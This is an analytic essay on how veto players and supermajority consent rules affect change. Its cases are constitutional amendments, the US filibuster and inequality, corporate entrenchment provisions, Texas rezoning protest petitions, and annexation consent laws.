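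These results do not show that veto players are unimportant under minority governments, because the researchers may have counted the wrong parties as veto players. When Curini and Zucchini included the opposition parties that support a minority cabinet, their model performed considerably better. If the theory did not apply to these governments, a better list of veto players should not have helped much.

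Angelova and colleagues write that separating the cabinet types considerably improves their model's predictive power. The improvement looks small to me in their figures. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, the model with only economic conditions and changes of government scores 0.301, and the one that adds distance and cabinet type scores 0.313.

Tsebelis had already found the same pattern in 1999 with a different list of laws, which is a stronger reason to take the result seriously. However, the two studies share many countries and some years.

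Counting measures also reveals little about their size. A coalition of parties with distant positions might pass many small measures as concessions to each partner, while a united government might abolish an entire benefit in one. The theory mainly predicts that large departures from the status quo will be rare, so a count that weights all measures equally may understate the effect of vetoes.

### Landmark and minor laws in the United States

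Howell and colleagues took the size of changes into account in a 2000 study, which Tsebelis (2021) summarises in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*. They sorted American federal laws into landmark, important and trivial ones, and compared periods of unified government with periods of divided government, when different parties controlled the presidency and at least part of Congress. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent. It made no substantial difference to the number of important laws, and the number of trivial laws rose.

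Someone who counted all the laws together could easily have concluded that divided government does not matter. The results also fit Tsebelis's theory better than Krehbiel's, which predicts gridlock under unified government too. Trivial laws may have increased because legislators who cannot agree on major bills spend their time on minor ones, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

In 2019, Crosson found something similar in American state legislatures. He estimated the size of each legislature's core and found that it had a larger effect on lawmaking once he accounted for the significance of bills. Tsebelis also found that in Europe, greater distance between veto players was associated with fewer significant laws but not with fewer minor ones.

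### The dispute over constitutional amendments

Amendment rules seem simpler to test, because most constitutions state what an amendment requires. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015) analysed 790 past and present constitutions and found that these rules had no reliable effect. The variables for amendment procedures were never statistically significant and often pointed in the wrong direction. A better predictor of amendments was "amendment culture", which Ginsburg and Melton define as a set of shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable.

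They measured those attitudes indirectly, using the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that this makes the amendment culture of the United States appear completely rigid, because the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state legislature, which is a good reason to expect no amendments, whatever Americans thought about amendment.

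The same difficulty can arise in any country that keeps its amendment rule when it replaces its constitution. Suppose a country requires a two-thirds majority under both its old and its new constitution, and rarely amends either. Researchers who include the old amendment rate in a statistical model may attribute the low new rate entirely to culture and find no effect of the two-thirds rule. Countries that changed their rule between constitutions would provide a better test, because the two explanations make different predictions for them.

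*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) measures culture in a way that does not depend on earlier amendments. It compares up to 128 periods of constitutional history in 54 countries, using national scores for traits such as individualism. More individualistic and long-term-oriented societies amended their constitutions more often, and societies that dislike uncertainty did so less often. But the scores come from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, so they may not represent whole countries or reflect how attitudes changed over time.

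### Tsebelis's index of rigidity

Tsebelis replied to Ginsburg and Melton with a new measure and a smaller sample. He included only the 94 countries that counted as democracies in 2013, and only their democratic years, because an amendment rule does not constrain a government that ignores its constitution.

His index adds up the share of votes that each elected body must provide. A simple majority in parliament counts as 0.5, and a referendum adds another 0.5. Greece needs a three-fifths majority in one parliament and a simple majority in another, with an election in between, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Where two chambers must agree, the score rises with the difference in their party composition, and two chambers with identical composition count as one. Germany requires two thirds in both chambers and scores about 0.86. Smaller obstacles, such as a quorum, add 0.01 each.

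A measure of rigidity should include both the thresholds and the number of bodies that must agree, because constitution-makers often use one in place of the other. Among countries where a single body approves amendments, 89 percent require at least a two-thirds majority. The figure falls to 63 percent where two bodies must agree and 52 percent where three must. A researcher who looked only at thresholds would therefore tend to rate countries with several veto players as more flexible than they are. This may help explain why earlier indexes often disagreed about which constitutions were rigid.

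The sum is still only a rough guide to how hard an amendment is to pass. A rule requiring unanimity in a single chamber would score 1.0, the same as a simple majority followed by a referendum, although a single legislator could block a change only under the unanimity rule. The index also leaves out the veto players' preferences, which are central to the theory. Tsebelis accepts this omission because preferences depend on the amendment and cannot be known in advance for 94 countries.

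With this index, more rigid constitutions were amended less often. A constitution one standard deviation more rigid than another had an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower. The average democracy in the sample amended its constitution in about one year in four, and Tsebelis calculates that adding a referendum requirement would roughly halve that rate. However, rigidity alone accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in amendment rates between countries.

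### Rules that prevent change and rules that permit it

Tsebelis thinks an amendment rule affects more than the average amendment rate. A rigid rule can prevent amendments, but politicians under a flexible rule may still not want any. Amendment rates should therefore be uniformly low among rigid constitutions and vary widely among flexible ones. Ordinary regression assumes that the spread of rates around the average is the same at every level of rigidity, so Tsebelis used a heteroskedastic regression, which estimates how both the average and the spread change with rigidity.

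Blake, Cozza and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* that India amends its constitution more than ten times as often as Spain, although the two countries have similarly flexible rules on Tsebelis's index.

Tsebelis asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three groups by importance. Amendments in the top group transformed at least one area of the constitution, for example by creating a new class of rights. Tsebelis then compared a model in which rigidity affects both the average and the scatter with one in which it has no effect. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if rigidity had no effect, was 0.008 for all amendments and below 0.001 for the more important ones.

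Tsebelis has since extended the analysis to 103 democracies, with similar results. The p-values are 0.002 for all amendments and 0.00007 for significant and fundamental ones together. The printed p-value for fundamental amendments alone is 1, which would mean no evidence of any effect. That must be a misprint, because the test statistic next to it, 80.64, corresponds to a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

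These figures combine the two effects, and most of the evidence on fundamental amendments comes from the scatter. If only the average can vary with rigidity, the p-value is 0.002 for all amendments and 0.039 for fundamental ones. The p-value for fundamental amendments rises to 0.16 when Tsebelis uses a stricter definition of democracy, which leaves 83 countries. Fundamental amendments are rare everywhere, so any difference in their average rate is hard to detect.

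An amendment rate cannot fall below zero, so if rigid rules push the average close to zero, the countries that have them will all have similar rates. This would happen even if rigidity cut every country's rate by the same proportion. The narrower scatter is what Tsebelis predicted, but it does not by itself show that flexible rules allow change without causing it. Pairs such as India and Spain are more direct evidence of that.

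### Parties, trust and amendment rules

Newer studies try to explain why countries with similar rules amend their constitutions at different rates. In the doctoral dissertation *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, Mussel counts the veto players that the amendment rule and the party system create together. Under a two-thirds rule, a party with 70 percent of the seats can pass an amendment alone, but one with 40 percent needs partners. Mussel finds that amendments are less likely with more veto players, even among countries with comparable rules. In American states where an amendment needs support from both parties, it is more likely to pass when the largest party has a larger share of the seats.

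Blake and colleagues add social capital, by which they mean trust and participation in civic life. They argue that trust makes it easier for politicians to strike bargains and for voters to accept them. In 57 democracies, amendments were rarer where the rules were more rigid, and more common where people trusted political institutions or took part in petitions, boycotts and protests. Membership of voluntary groups had no clear effect.

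They also followed 80 democracies over time. In 16 of them, the rigidity score changed from year to year because elections altered the party composition of the legislature. In these countries, amendments became less likely when the two chambers differed more. This is useful evidence for the veto player theory because comparing a country with itself makes it harder to attribute the result to a national culture of amending the constitution.

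An additional stage in the procedure can even help a change to pass. *The Social Foundations of Constitutional Innovation* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ireland repealed its constitutional ban on abortion. Before parliament put the question to a referendum, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people spent five weekends hearing evidence and discussing it. Voters then approved the change by a large margin. Trust in politicians was low after the economic crisis, and the book argues that voters were more willing to listen to recommendations from other citizens.

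### What makes these effects hard to measure

All these studies need an estimate of the status quo, which is difficult to place on a scale. Angelova and colleagues use the average position of the governments in office over the previous four years, reasoning that governments move policy towards their own views. But according to the theory, a government with distant veto players often cannot do that. The law may still reflect the views of a government from decades earlier, so the estimate is likely to be least accurate where vetoes have been most effective.

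Politicians also tend not to propose changes they expect to fail. A high success rate for bills may therefore mean that vetoes are weak, or that they are so strong that politicians propose only safe bills. Counting the changes that pass avoids this problem, because a change that is never proposed is left out of the count, just as a defeated one is. But the count is also low when nobody wants change. Measures of demand, such as recessions and changes of government, help to distinguish strong vetoes from low demand, though they don't measure how much people wanted a particular reform.

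People who face a difficult amendment rule may also get what they want without an amendment. In the 1930s, advisers urged President Franklin Roosevelt to seek a constitutional amendment that would stop the Supreme Court from striking down his social security programme. An amendment needed the approval of 36 of the 48 states, so 13 could block it, and Roosevelt complained that those 13 might contain only five percent of the voters. He relied on an ordinary law instead, and the court upheld it in 1937. A count of amendments leaves out this change, even though it altered what Americans expect from their government.

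Replacing a constitution is another way around its amendment rule. Amending the Articles of Confederation required the consent of all thirteen states. The delegates sent to Philadelphia in 1787 to propose amendments instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it. Tsebelis includes only constitutions that were in force in 2013, so his sample leaves out any that countries had already replaced because they were too rigid.

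Finally, countries choose their own rules, and parties choose their own coalition partners. A divided society may adopt a strict amendment rule because its groups distrust one another, and that distrust would make agreement hard under any rule. Parties that are far apart may form a coalition only after settling on a list of reforms, which would make their differences seem like less of an obstacle than they are. Comparing the same country at different times rules out influences that stay constant, but amendment rules seldom change. In the 16 countries that Blake and colleagues could follow over time, the variation came from the parties in the legislature, so this evidence does not show what would happen if a country raised its threshold from a simple majority to two thirds.

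## Finding who gains when change is blocked

Suppose a state has a minimum wage of $10 an hour, requires a two-thirds vote to change it, and passes no change for twenty years. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the wage at the end buys what about $5.50 bought at the start, so employers have gained from the deadlock. But if the only serious proposals in those years were to abolish the minimum wage, the two-thirds rule protected workers.

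Both could be true of the same law, and counting the changes that passed would not show either. To find out who gained, we need to know who does well under the existing law, whether events are making that law better or worse for them, and which proposals would have passed if fewer votes had been required.

### Laws that drift

Political scientists call it policy drift when events alter the effect of a law that stays the same, as when inflation eroded the American minimum wage under Reagan. The same has happened since 2009, when the federal minimum wage reached $7.25. In a report for the Roosevelt Institute, which argues for progressive economic policy, Kelly and Morgan (2026) estimate that it would have been nearly $11 in 2025 if it had kept up with inflation. It has lost about a third of its purchasing power without a vote in Congress.

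Who gains from drift depends on how legislators wrote the law. American Social Security pensions rise automatically with prices, so pensioners keep their purchasing power when Congress does nothing. If a tax applies to incomes above a fixed dollar amount, inflation makes more people owe it every year, and the treasury gains.

New products can have the same effect as inflation. Kelly and Morgan's example is the credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower fails to repay. Financial regulations predated these swaps and left the industry free to earn enormous sums from them before the 2008 crisis. In a settled industry, old regulations may instead keep out new competitors, in which case established firms gain if the regulations stay unchanged.

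### Bills that a simple majority would have passed

The filibuster lets 41 senators stop most bills, and failed votes to end debate provide a partial record of what it has stopped. Emily DiVito of the Roosevelt Institute examined bills since 1947 that concerned workers' power or corporate influence. The political scientist Nathan Kelly reports in Equitable Growth's *The effects of the filibuster on U.S. economic policymaking* that 49 of these bills won at least 50 votes to end debate but fell short of 60. Nine would probably have become law if the Senate had approved them, and eight of them would have expanded workers' rights or limited corporate power.

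This is fairly direct evidence of who lost on this subject, but DiVito chose the subject, so the eight-to-one split may not hold for other kinds of bill. Kelly adds that the record leaves out bills that party leaders never brought to a vote because they expected to lose. A lower threshold would also have changed what senators proposed. For example, business groups that could never find 60 votes to weaken unions might have tried for 51.

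The filibuster also protected people who were not rich. Kelly cites a finding by Sarah Binder and Steven Smith that half of the bills defeated by filibusters between 1917 and 1994 concerned civil rights. Racial segregation was part of the status quo in many of those years, and people at every income level defended it.

Opinion surveys can also show who wanted a change. In 2005 Martin Gilens reported that American policy was almost unrelated to what people on low and middle incomes wanted, and many writers have taken this as proof that the rich decide what passes. His finding rests on survey questions on which income groups disagreed. Peter Enns argues that leaving out the other questions produced a Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. His article is quoted in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026),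 a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

### Top incomes and the US Senate

Enns nevertheless thinks that gridlock has helped the rich. In *Conditional status quo bias and top income shares*, Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2014) studied the share of American income, before taxes and benefits, that went to the top 1 percent of earners between 1940 and 2007. That share was much higher at the end of the period than in the middle, although the Constitution had hardly changed, so constitutional vetoes alone cannot explain the rise.

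They argue that the bias towards the status quo is conditional. As in Tsebelis's theory, the same vetoes block more when the politicians who must agree are further apart politically. Vetoes also matter more when inequality is already growing fast, because reversing it would then take a more drastic law.

Enns and colleagues measured the first condition by the ideological distance between the median senator and the senator whose vote can end a filibuster, now the 60th. This distance is one part of the gridlock interval. They also used an index of how much legislation Congress produced. The top share rose when the distance was greater and fell when Congress was more productive, even after they allowed for tax cuts and financial deregulation. Other measures of polarisation did not have a similar effect.

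In *Status Quo Bias Models*, Kelly gives estimates from a later version of the model. It predicts each year's change in the top share from the previous year's top share, the distance in the Senate and other conditions. The table shows the predicted results, starting from an average year, if the distance grows by 0.1 on the scale of senators' ideology.

| | Core model | Also controlling for taxes, deregulation and interest rates |
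|---|---|---|
| Rise in the top share after one year | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Approximate 95 percent interval | 0.3 to 1.4 points | 0.3 points lower to 1.6 points higher |
| Eventual rise if the distance stays wider | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |

The eventual rise is larger because the effect builds up over several years. The top share ranged only from about 9 to 23 percent over the period, so 4.5 points would be a very large effect. The extra controls shrink that estimate by two thirds and leave the one-year estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. But those controls may be too strict. If gridlock helps the rich by keeping Congress from raising their taxes, holding tax rates constant removes part of the effect Kelly wants to measure.

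The result for legislation is steadier. When the index of legislative output is one standard deviation higher, the top share is about half a point lower the next year. The estimate has the same sign in all five of Kelly's versions, though it halves when he accounts for which party controls each chamber. As with other counts of laws, low output may also reflect low demand for legislation.

The core model estimates 13 coefficients and a constant from 67 years of one country's history. Polarisation and the top share both rose steeply after about 1980, but so did foreign trade and the use of computers. Without a comparison country that differs from the United States only in its Senate, this history can settle little about the Senate's effect. The Senate also lowered the threshold for ending a filibuster in 1975, shortly before the top share began its long rise. This does not refute the theory,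 since senators also became more polarised.

There is also a statistical dispute. Two series that both drift upwards can appear related when they are not, and Kelly uses an error correction model, which is meant to deal with this. Grant and Lebo, in *Error Correction Methods with Political Time Series*, argued that political scientists had misunderstood essential points about this type of model. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) replied that nearly all the problems came from misapplying the model or misreading its results. Kraft (2021) then used earlier work by Kelly, with Enns and with Volscho, to illustrate one such error, which is to conclude that all the variables move together in the long run when the usual test can show only that some of them do.

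Kelly and Morgan also report that inaction in Congress had no detectable effect on the top share when inequality was low, but raised it when inequality was moderate or high. If so, congressional inaction helped the rich far more in the 1990s than in the early 1950s. However, nearly all the years of high inequality in their data came after 1980, so anything else that changed around then could explain the difference. They acknowledge that their results do not prove causation, and they think inequality also makes Congress less active.

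### Inequality in other democracies

Comparing countries is one way around the single-country problem. In *Comparative Perspectives on Inequality and the Quality of Democracy*, Stepan and Linz (2011) counted what they call electorally generated veto players in 23 long-standing democracies with advanced economies. Slightly more than half had one, most of the rest had two, and Switzerland and Australia had three. Only the United States had four, namely the House, the Senate, the president and, on some matters, the states. They report that countries with more veto players tend to be more unequal.

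Farrell, in *How Enduring Is American Economic Inequality?*, quotes their figures for the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The American figure reached its lowest point, 0.388, in 1968 and had risen to 0.469 by 2009. In the mid-1970s the index was between 0.20 and 0.25 in France, Britain, Sweden and Finland, and 0.36 in Canada.

The number of veto players might help to explain why the United States was more unequal than the others even in its best year. It cannot explain the rise since then, because the number stayed at four. Inequality also grew in countries with fewer vetoes. Hopkin and Lynch (2016) note that it increased in 17 of 22 OECD countries between 1985 and the late 2000s, so American vetoes can explain at most why the rise was steeper in the United States.

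With so few countries, one extreme case can also strongly affect a correlation, and the United States is extreme on both measures. Farrell says in The American Prospect that Stepan and Linz should have engaged with less convenient research on public opinion. If American voters want less redistribution than Swedish voters, that may also help explain why the two countries' taxes and benefits differ.

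Their count also leaves out coalition parties. They list one veto player for Austria, although two parties have often governed it together and Tsebelis would count both. Using his method would therefore add many vetoes in some of Europe's more equal countries, which might weaken or eliminate the link between vetoes and inequality.

Birchfield and Crepaz (1998), in *The impact of constitutional structures and collective and competitive veto points*, distinguish collective from competitive veto points. Veto points are collective when the parties sit in the same body, deal with one another face to face and share responsibility for the result, as in a coalition cabinet. They are competitive when separate institutions can block each other, as a president and a legislature can. In 18 OECD countries at two dates, collective veto points were associated with lower income inequality and competitive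 ones with higher.

A possible reason is that coalition partners find it hard to blame each other for failure, since voters can see that they govern together. They have to trade concessions, and each may get something for its own supporters. But a president and a hostile Congress can each blame the other.

Crepaz and Moser (2004), in *The Impact of Collective and Competitive Veto Points on Public Expenditures*, found a matching pattern in public spending, which collective veto points raised and competitive ones lowered. Kelly and Morgan cite this article for their claim that countries with more veto players redistribute less, but it supports the claim only for competitive veto points.

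Birchfield and Crepaz had only 36 observations, and their two types of veto are hard to separate from the rest of a political system. Countries with coalition governments mostly have proportional representation, which may bring parties of the centre and left into office more often. Those parties might have reduced inequality even if coalition partners had no veto. Levels of inequality at two dates also cannot show whether the vetoes helped create generous welfare states or only made them hard to cut afterwards.

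### Welfare programmes behind a veto

Once a welfare programme is law, its recipients benefit from the status quo, and anyone who wants to cut the programme needs the consent of every veto player. Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010) examined public spending in 33 parliamentary democracies between 1972 and 2000. Single-party governments raised or reduced spending as their finances allowed. Coalitions found it harder to cut spending in bad times and to increase it in good ones, because each partner had a veto.

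These results need not conflict with those of Crepaz and Moser, who link collective veto points to higher spending. If a country already spends a lot when its coalition takes office, mutual vetoes will help to keep spending high. By the same reasoning, a country that starts with a small welfare state would tend to keep it small.

A presidential veto protected American health programmes in 1995. Republicans had won majorities in both chambers and passed a budget bill that would have reduced planned spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The bill would also have replaced the federal guarantee of Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, with fixed grants to the states. President Clinton vetoed it in December, and Medicaid kept its guarantee because the Republicans were well short of the two thirds they needed to override him. A competitive veto, in Birchfield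 and Crepaz's terms, thus protected a programme for the poor.

The veto protected welfare only as long as the president was willing to use it. Clinton vetoed a separate welfare bill in January 1996, but in August he signed a revised version that ended the federal guarantee of cash support for poor families. States instead received grants fixed in dollars, which inflation has eroded ever since. People who want to restore the grants' value need a new law, so the vetoes in the American system now work against them.

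### Supermajority rules in companies

Companies provide far more cases than countries do. Their incumbents are the directors and senior managers, who keep their posts unless the shareholders or a buyer remove them. *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) looked at 24 provisions that can favour them and built an "entrenchment index" from six that shareholders had often voted against.

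Two of the six are supermajority requirements, one for mergers and one for changes to the charter, the company's constitution. The third limits shareholders' power to change the bylaws, usually also through a supermajority. The fourth is a staggered board, in which only some directors are up for election each year, so shareholders cannot replace a majority at once. The last two are poison pills, which in practice stop a hostile bidder from buying the company while its board objects, and golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

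Suppose a merger needs the votes of two thirds of all shares, and the owners of 20 percent of the shares never vote. Managers who own 14 percent can then block the merger, even if every other voter is in favour. Lawyers interviewed by Bebchuk and colleagues called such requirements a second line of defence, because they can work even after the managers' allies have lost control of the board.

Each company scores one point for each provision it has. Bebchuk and colleagues compared the scores with Tobin's Q, which is roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Between 1992 and 2002, each additional point was associated with a Tobin's Q about 4 percent lower, after adjustment for industry. Each of the six provisions had a negative association with Tobin's Q when tested separately, but the other 18 together did not. Between 1990 and 2003, an investor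 who bought companies with a score of zero and bet against those with five or six would have earned about 7 percent a year more than standard measures of risk predict.

Poor performance might cause entrenchment rather than result from it, since managers of a struggling company have the most reason to fear a takeover. To check this, Bebchuk and colleagues tested whether companies with high scores in 1990 were worth less at the end of the period, after allowing for their value in 1990, and whether a company's value tended to fall when its score rose. Both were true, but they do not claim to have proved that the provisions reduce value.

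In *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*, Cremers, Masconale and Sepe reached a different conclusion with data from 1978 to 2008. They divided the same six provisions by whether shareholders had to approve them.

| | Who can adopt it | Association with company value |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | Board and shareholders together | Higher |
| Supermajority for charter changes | Board and shareholders together | Higher |
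| Supermajority for mergers | Board and shareholders together | Higher |
| Supermajority for bylaw changes | Board alone | Lower |
| Poison pill | Board alone | Lower |
| Golden parachute | Board alone | Lower |

Cremers and colleagues explain the upper half of the table as a commitment problem. A research project may reduce profits for several years before it pays off, and shareholders cannot easily distinguish it from bad management. If they can dismiss the directors after one poor year, the directors will avoid such projects. Shareholders can commit to waiting by agreeing to a rule that makes dismissal or a takeover harder. In line with this, the benefit appeared greater in companies that did more long-term innovation or depended more on the loyalty of employees and customers.

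Part of the disagreement may come from what each team compared. A company might adopt a staggered board because it is doing badly, and then recover somewhat. It would still be worth less than other companies, but more than it would have been without the staggered board. Comparing it with other companies would then make the staggered board look harmful, while following the same company over time would make the board look useful.

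Bebchuk and colleagues followed companies over time, but staggered boards rarely changed in the years they studied, and only about 3 percent of companies had a supermajority rule for charter changes. Golden parachutes spread from 53 to about 70 percent of companies, and limits on bylaw changes from 14.5 to about 23 percent. Much of what they learned from changes within companies therefore concerned these two provisions, which Cremers and colleagues also associate with lower value. The longer data set goes back to years before many companies had adopted any of these defences.

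This reconciles the two sets of correlations better than it reconciles the two theories. A supermajority requirement for mergers cannot raise and lower the same company's value at once, but it could well help a company with a long research programme and harm one whose managers simply want to keep their jobs. In that case, the average effect would depend on which companies are in the sample.

In 2003 and 2004 every advisory resolution against supermajority provisions passed, with an average of 67 percent of the votes cast. These results don't settle whether the provisions harmed shareholders. Shareholders may have opposed them because they were harmful, but the votes are also consistent with the commitment theory, since a promise to wait is useful only if the people who made it may later want to break it. Many of those voting in 2003 had probably never approved the provisions, although they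 had bought their shares with them in force.

### Who wants the law to stay as it is

Kelly and Morgan want to make policy change easier in the United States, and they accept that this would also make progressive laws easier to repeal. They expect progressives to gain on balance, because conservatives and the very rich are more often content with existing policy. That is plausible for a country where the minimum wage loses value every year unless lawmakers raise it. It was less true in 1995, when conservatives wanted the change and a veto kept Medicaid in place, and it may be false in a country where generous benefits are already law and rise automatically with prices.

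The evidence therefore suggests that vetoes help whoever the status quo favours, not the rich in particular. The beneficiaries can be high earners, Medicaid patients, company directors or landowners, and vetoes can stop helping them if the law drifts against them.

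## Judging consent rules that guard land boundaries

Some consent rules directly protect boundaries in which landowners have a stake. For almost a century, neighbours in Texas could make it harder for a city council to redraw a zoning district, and in many states a city needs the agreement of the people it wants to annex. These rules have a long record, unlike proposals for AI systems that would guard boundaries.

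### Protests against rezoning in Texas

A zoning map divides a city into districts and sets what owners may build in each. A developer who wants to put flats on land reserved for houses usually needs the council to rezone it. Until September 2025, owners of 20 percent of the land within 200 feet of the site could file a protest called a valid petition. If they did, the rezoning needed the votes of three fourths of the council instead of a simple majority.

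In 2024 San Antonio's council voted 7 to 4 for Vista Park, an affordable housing project, but the project failed because neighbours had filed a petition that triggered a three-fourths requirement, according to the San Antonio Report. On a council of eleven, this raised the votes needed for the rezoning from six to nine and cut the number of opponents needed to block it from six to three. The city lost tens of millions of dollars in tax credits, according to *New Texas housing laws cut red tape, but don’t guarantee more housing* (Peck, 2025). The seven votes would have been enough under a simple majority, although council members presumably knew the threshold when they voted, and it is easier to support an unpopular project that is going to fail anyway.

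Rounding raises the threshold further on small councils. Three fourths of seven is 5.25, so a seven-member council needs six votes (86 percent), and two opponents can block a project. In Oklahoma, five of seven votes are enough after a protest.

The threshold is a share of all members, so absences count against a project. *Council approves 90-foot building for South Congress neighborhood* (Clifton, 2024) reports that an Austin project with 275 flats passed in 2024 with exactly the nine votes it needed. One member voted no and another was absent. If one supporter had also been absent, the project would have failed.

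The 20 percent that triggers a protest is measured by land area, not by number of people. A square site with sides of 200 feet covers just under an acre, and the band around it covers about 6.6 acres. Owners of 1.3 acres can therefore force the higher threshold, and a single business may own that much. This happened in Plano, where a landowner wanted to build a retirement home. Four neighbouring owners supported it, but one who held 20 percent of the surrounding land objected, and the rezoning failed. *Valid Petitions and Limited Government in Texas*, the Mercatus Center's testimony to a committee of the state legislature, describes the case.

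Defenders of the rule usually argue that neighbours bear most of the burden of a new building. Marc Whyte, the councilman for the district where Vista Park would have stood, told the San Antonio Report that people buy land partly because of what can be built around it. On this view, zoning is a kind of promise, and a bare majority should not be able to break it. The mayor, Ron Nirenberg, called the rule anti-democratic and linked it to a history of keeping people out. The rule's model was New York's zoning code of 1916, which Fifth Avenue merchants supported to keep garment factories and Jewish tenements away. If owners of 20 percent of the adjacent land protested, New York's code required the city's governing body to be unanimous.

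### How often neighbours protested and what it cost

For the Mercatus Center's *Mostly Invisible*, Salim Furth and Whit Ewen collected petitions from a dozen Texas cities. They found 20 in Austin over two years, three in Dallas over 15 months, and four in ten other North Texas cities in 2021 and 2022. San Antonio had none in 2021 and two in 2022. In Austin, a quarter of proposed multifamily rezonings faced a petition, compared with 5 percent of commercial ones. One signature would have been enough for 5 of the 16 petitions they examined in Austin and Dallas.

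Petitions rarely ended a project. Furth and Ewen compared 27 of the more complicated rezonings that began in Austin in 2021. Those with petitions tended to spend months before the council, and their owners more often got less than they had requested. On Stobaugh Street, for example, the owners asked for dense multifamily zoning, and city staff recommended a less dense category. After neighbours petitioned, the council approved an even more restrictive one.

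That vote was unanimous, so the neighbours' arguments may have mattered more than the threshold. Neighbours are also more likely to protest large or unpopular projects, which would probably take longer anyway. The comparison therefore cannot show how much delay the three-fourths rule caused.

The greater harm may come from projects that developers never propose. One builder of starter homes told Furth and Ewen that he talks to neighbours first and walks away if they object, which ends about half his projects. Of 28 proposed rezonings for multifamily housing in Austin, only four were on local roads. The rest were on main roads, often without sidewalks, where well-organised homeowners are less likely to object.

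This evidence comes from interviews with seven people in the development business, and the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, wants to weaken or abolish the petitions. Even under a simple-majority rule, some builders would avoid hostile neighbours, because those neighbours vote in council elections.

### What House Bill 24 changed

The petition also threatened plans for whole cities. In 2022 a court blocked Austin's attempt to rewrite its zoning code, in a case where objections from 1.4 percent of the population had been enough to require a supermajority. The Texas Legislature responded in 2025 with *H.B. No. 24*, which applies to changes proposed from 1 September 2025. The table gives its rules and the votes needed on a council of eleven.

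| Proposed change | Owners who must sign a protest | Votes needed after a protest |
|---|---|---|
| More housing on particular sites | 60 percent of the land within 200 feet | 6 |
| More housing on particular sites | 20 percent of the land being rezoned | 9 |
| Other changes to particular sites | 20 percent of either area | 9 |
| A new code or map for the whole city, or more housing throughout a zoning district or along a major road | No protest available | Ordinary vote |

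A project with shops or offices still counts as housing if they are only on the ground floor of residential buildings and take up no more than 35 percent of the development. Neighbours of such a project have almost no veto left. Even if the owners of all the surrounding land sign an objection, the council needs only a majority of all its members to approve the project, so the objection makes a difference only when some members are absent or abstain.

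State Representative John Bryant argued during the debate that homeowners would lose their protection against commercial and industrial buildings next door, The Texas Tribune reported. They keep that protection for a single site, because a warehouse still falls under the old rule. Bryant's objection is stronger for citywide plans, since a new zoning map could place a warehouse district beside houses by an ordinary vote.

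The new law also makes some changes easier to pass than to reverse. Six council members can rezone a lot for flats. If a later council wants to restore the old limit, the owner holds all the land being rezoned and can protest, which raises the threshold to nine votes. Before 2025, a protest could make it equally hard to loosen or tighten a site's rules, but the rule now favours whoever already has permission to build.

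Evidence of the law's effect is still thin. Fechter (2026), in *Texas law that declaws NIMBYs is resurrecting housing projects*, describes a church in a wealthy part of Austin that wanted to turn its land into 64 flats for people on lower incomes. The owners of 29 properties petitioned against the plan, but the council approved it. Fechter cites the new law as one key reason for the approval. But the vote was unanimous, so the project would also have passed under the old threshold, unless some members supported it only because their votes could no longer decide the outcome. It is not clear how many developments have benefited so far, according to *The new Texas law declawing NIMBYs*, Planetizen's reprint of Fechter's article.

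Building figures do not settle the question, because another housing law took effect on the same day. It lets owners in the largest cities turn offices, shopping centres and warehouses into flats without rezoning. The Texas Tribune reported in July 2026 that a coalition that supported that law credits it with at least 8,400 flats. The newspaper found "mixed success" for a law intended to help councils approve housing, presumably House Bill 24. High interest rates and falling rents also discourage building, whatever the consent threshold.

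### Annexation with and without consent

When a city annexes land, it extends its boundary to include it. Residents of that land start paying city taxes and come under city rules, and in return they get services such as policing and sewers. The U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Local Boundary Commissions* (1992) distinguishes "easy" states, where a city can add land more or less at will, from "tough" ones, where landowners or voters in the area can refuse. Where all the land already belongs to some municipality, a merger usually needs a majority in each municipality involved, and boundaries rarely change.

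Before 1959, people in the area voted on annexations in North Carolina and rejected two of every five proposals, according to Ubell's *Consent Not Required* (2005). Cities abandoned other proposals rather than bear the cost of an election. Most expansions came through special acts of the state legislature, which required no local vote. From 1959, a council could annex developed land next to the city after a public hearing and without a local vote, provided that it supplied services on a fixed timetable.

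North Carolina's cities completed 3,906 annexations between 1999 and 2003, but that total includes both those that landowners requested and those that they opposed. Measuring the 1959 law's effect would also require a matching total for the 1950s. The failure of two in five proposals that reached a vote is better evidence that consent mattered, although most still passed.

North Carolina has since gone back to requiring consent. An undated State of Tennessee table, *Annexation by Consent*, lists it among the states where a majority of resident voters must agree to annexation.

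Texas moved in the same direction. A city there could once annex nearby unincorporated land equal to 10 percent of its area each year without asking the residents. Under a 2017 law, if fewer than 200 people live in the area, more than half of its registered voters must sign a petition, and so must more than half of the landowners if those voters do not own more than half of the land. In areas with more people, the city must win a majority in an election. Zech (2022) explains that the law at first covered cities in counties with at least 500,000 people, and other counties could opt in. Six counties did so in November 2018, with an average of 75.5 percent in favour, according to Homeownership Matters' *Texas legislature Ends Forced Annexation*. In 2019 the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to consent annexation requirements* extended the rule to cities statewide, with exceptions for places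 such as industrial districts and city-owned airports.

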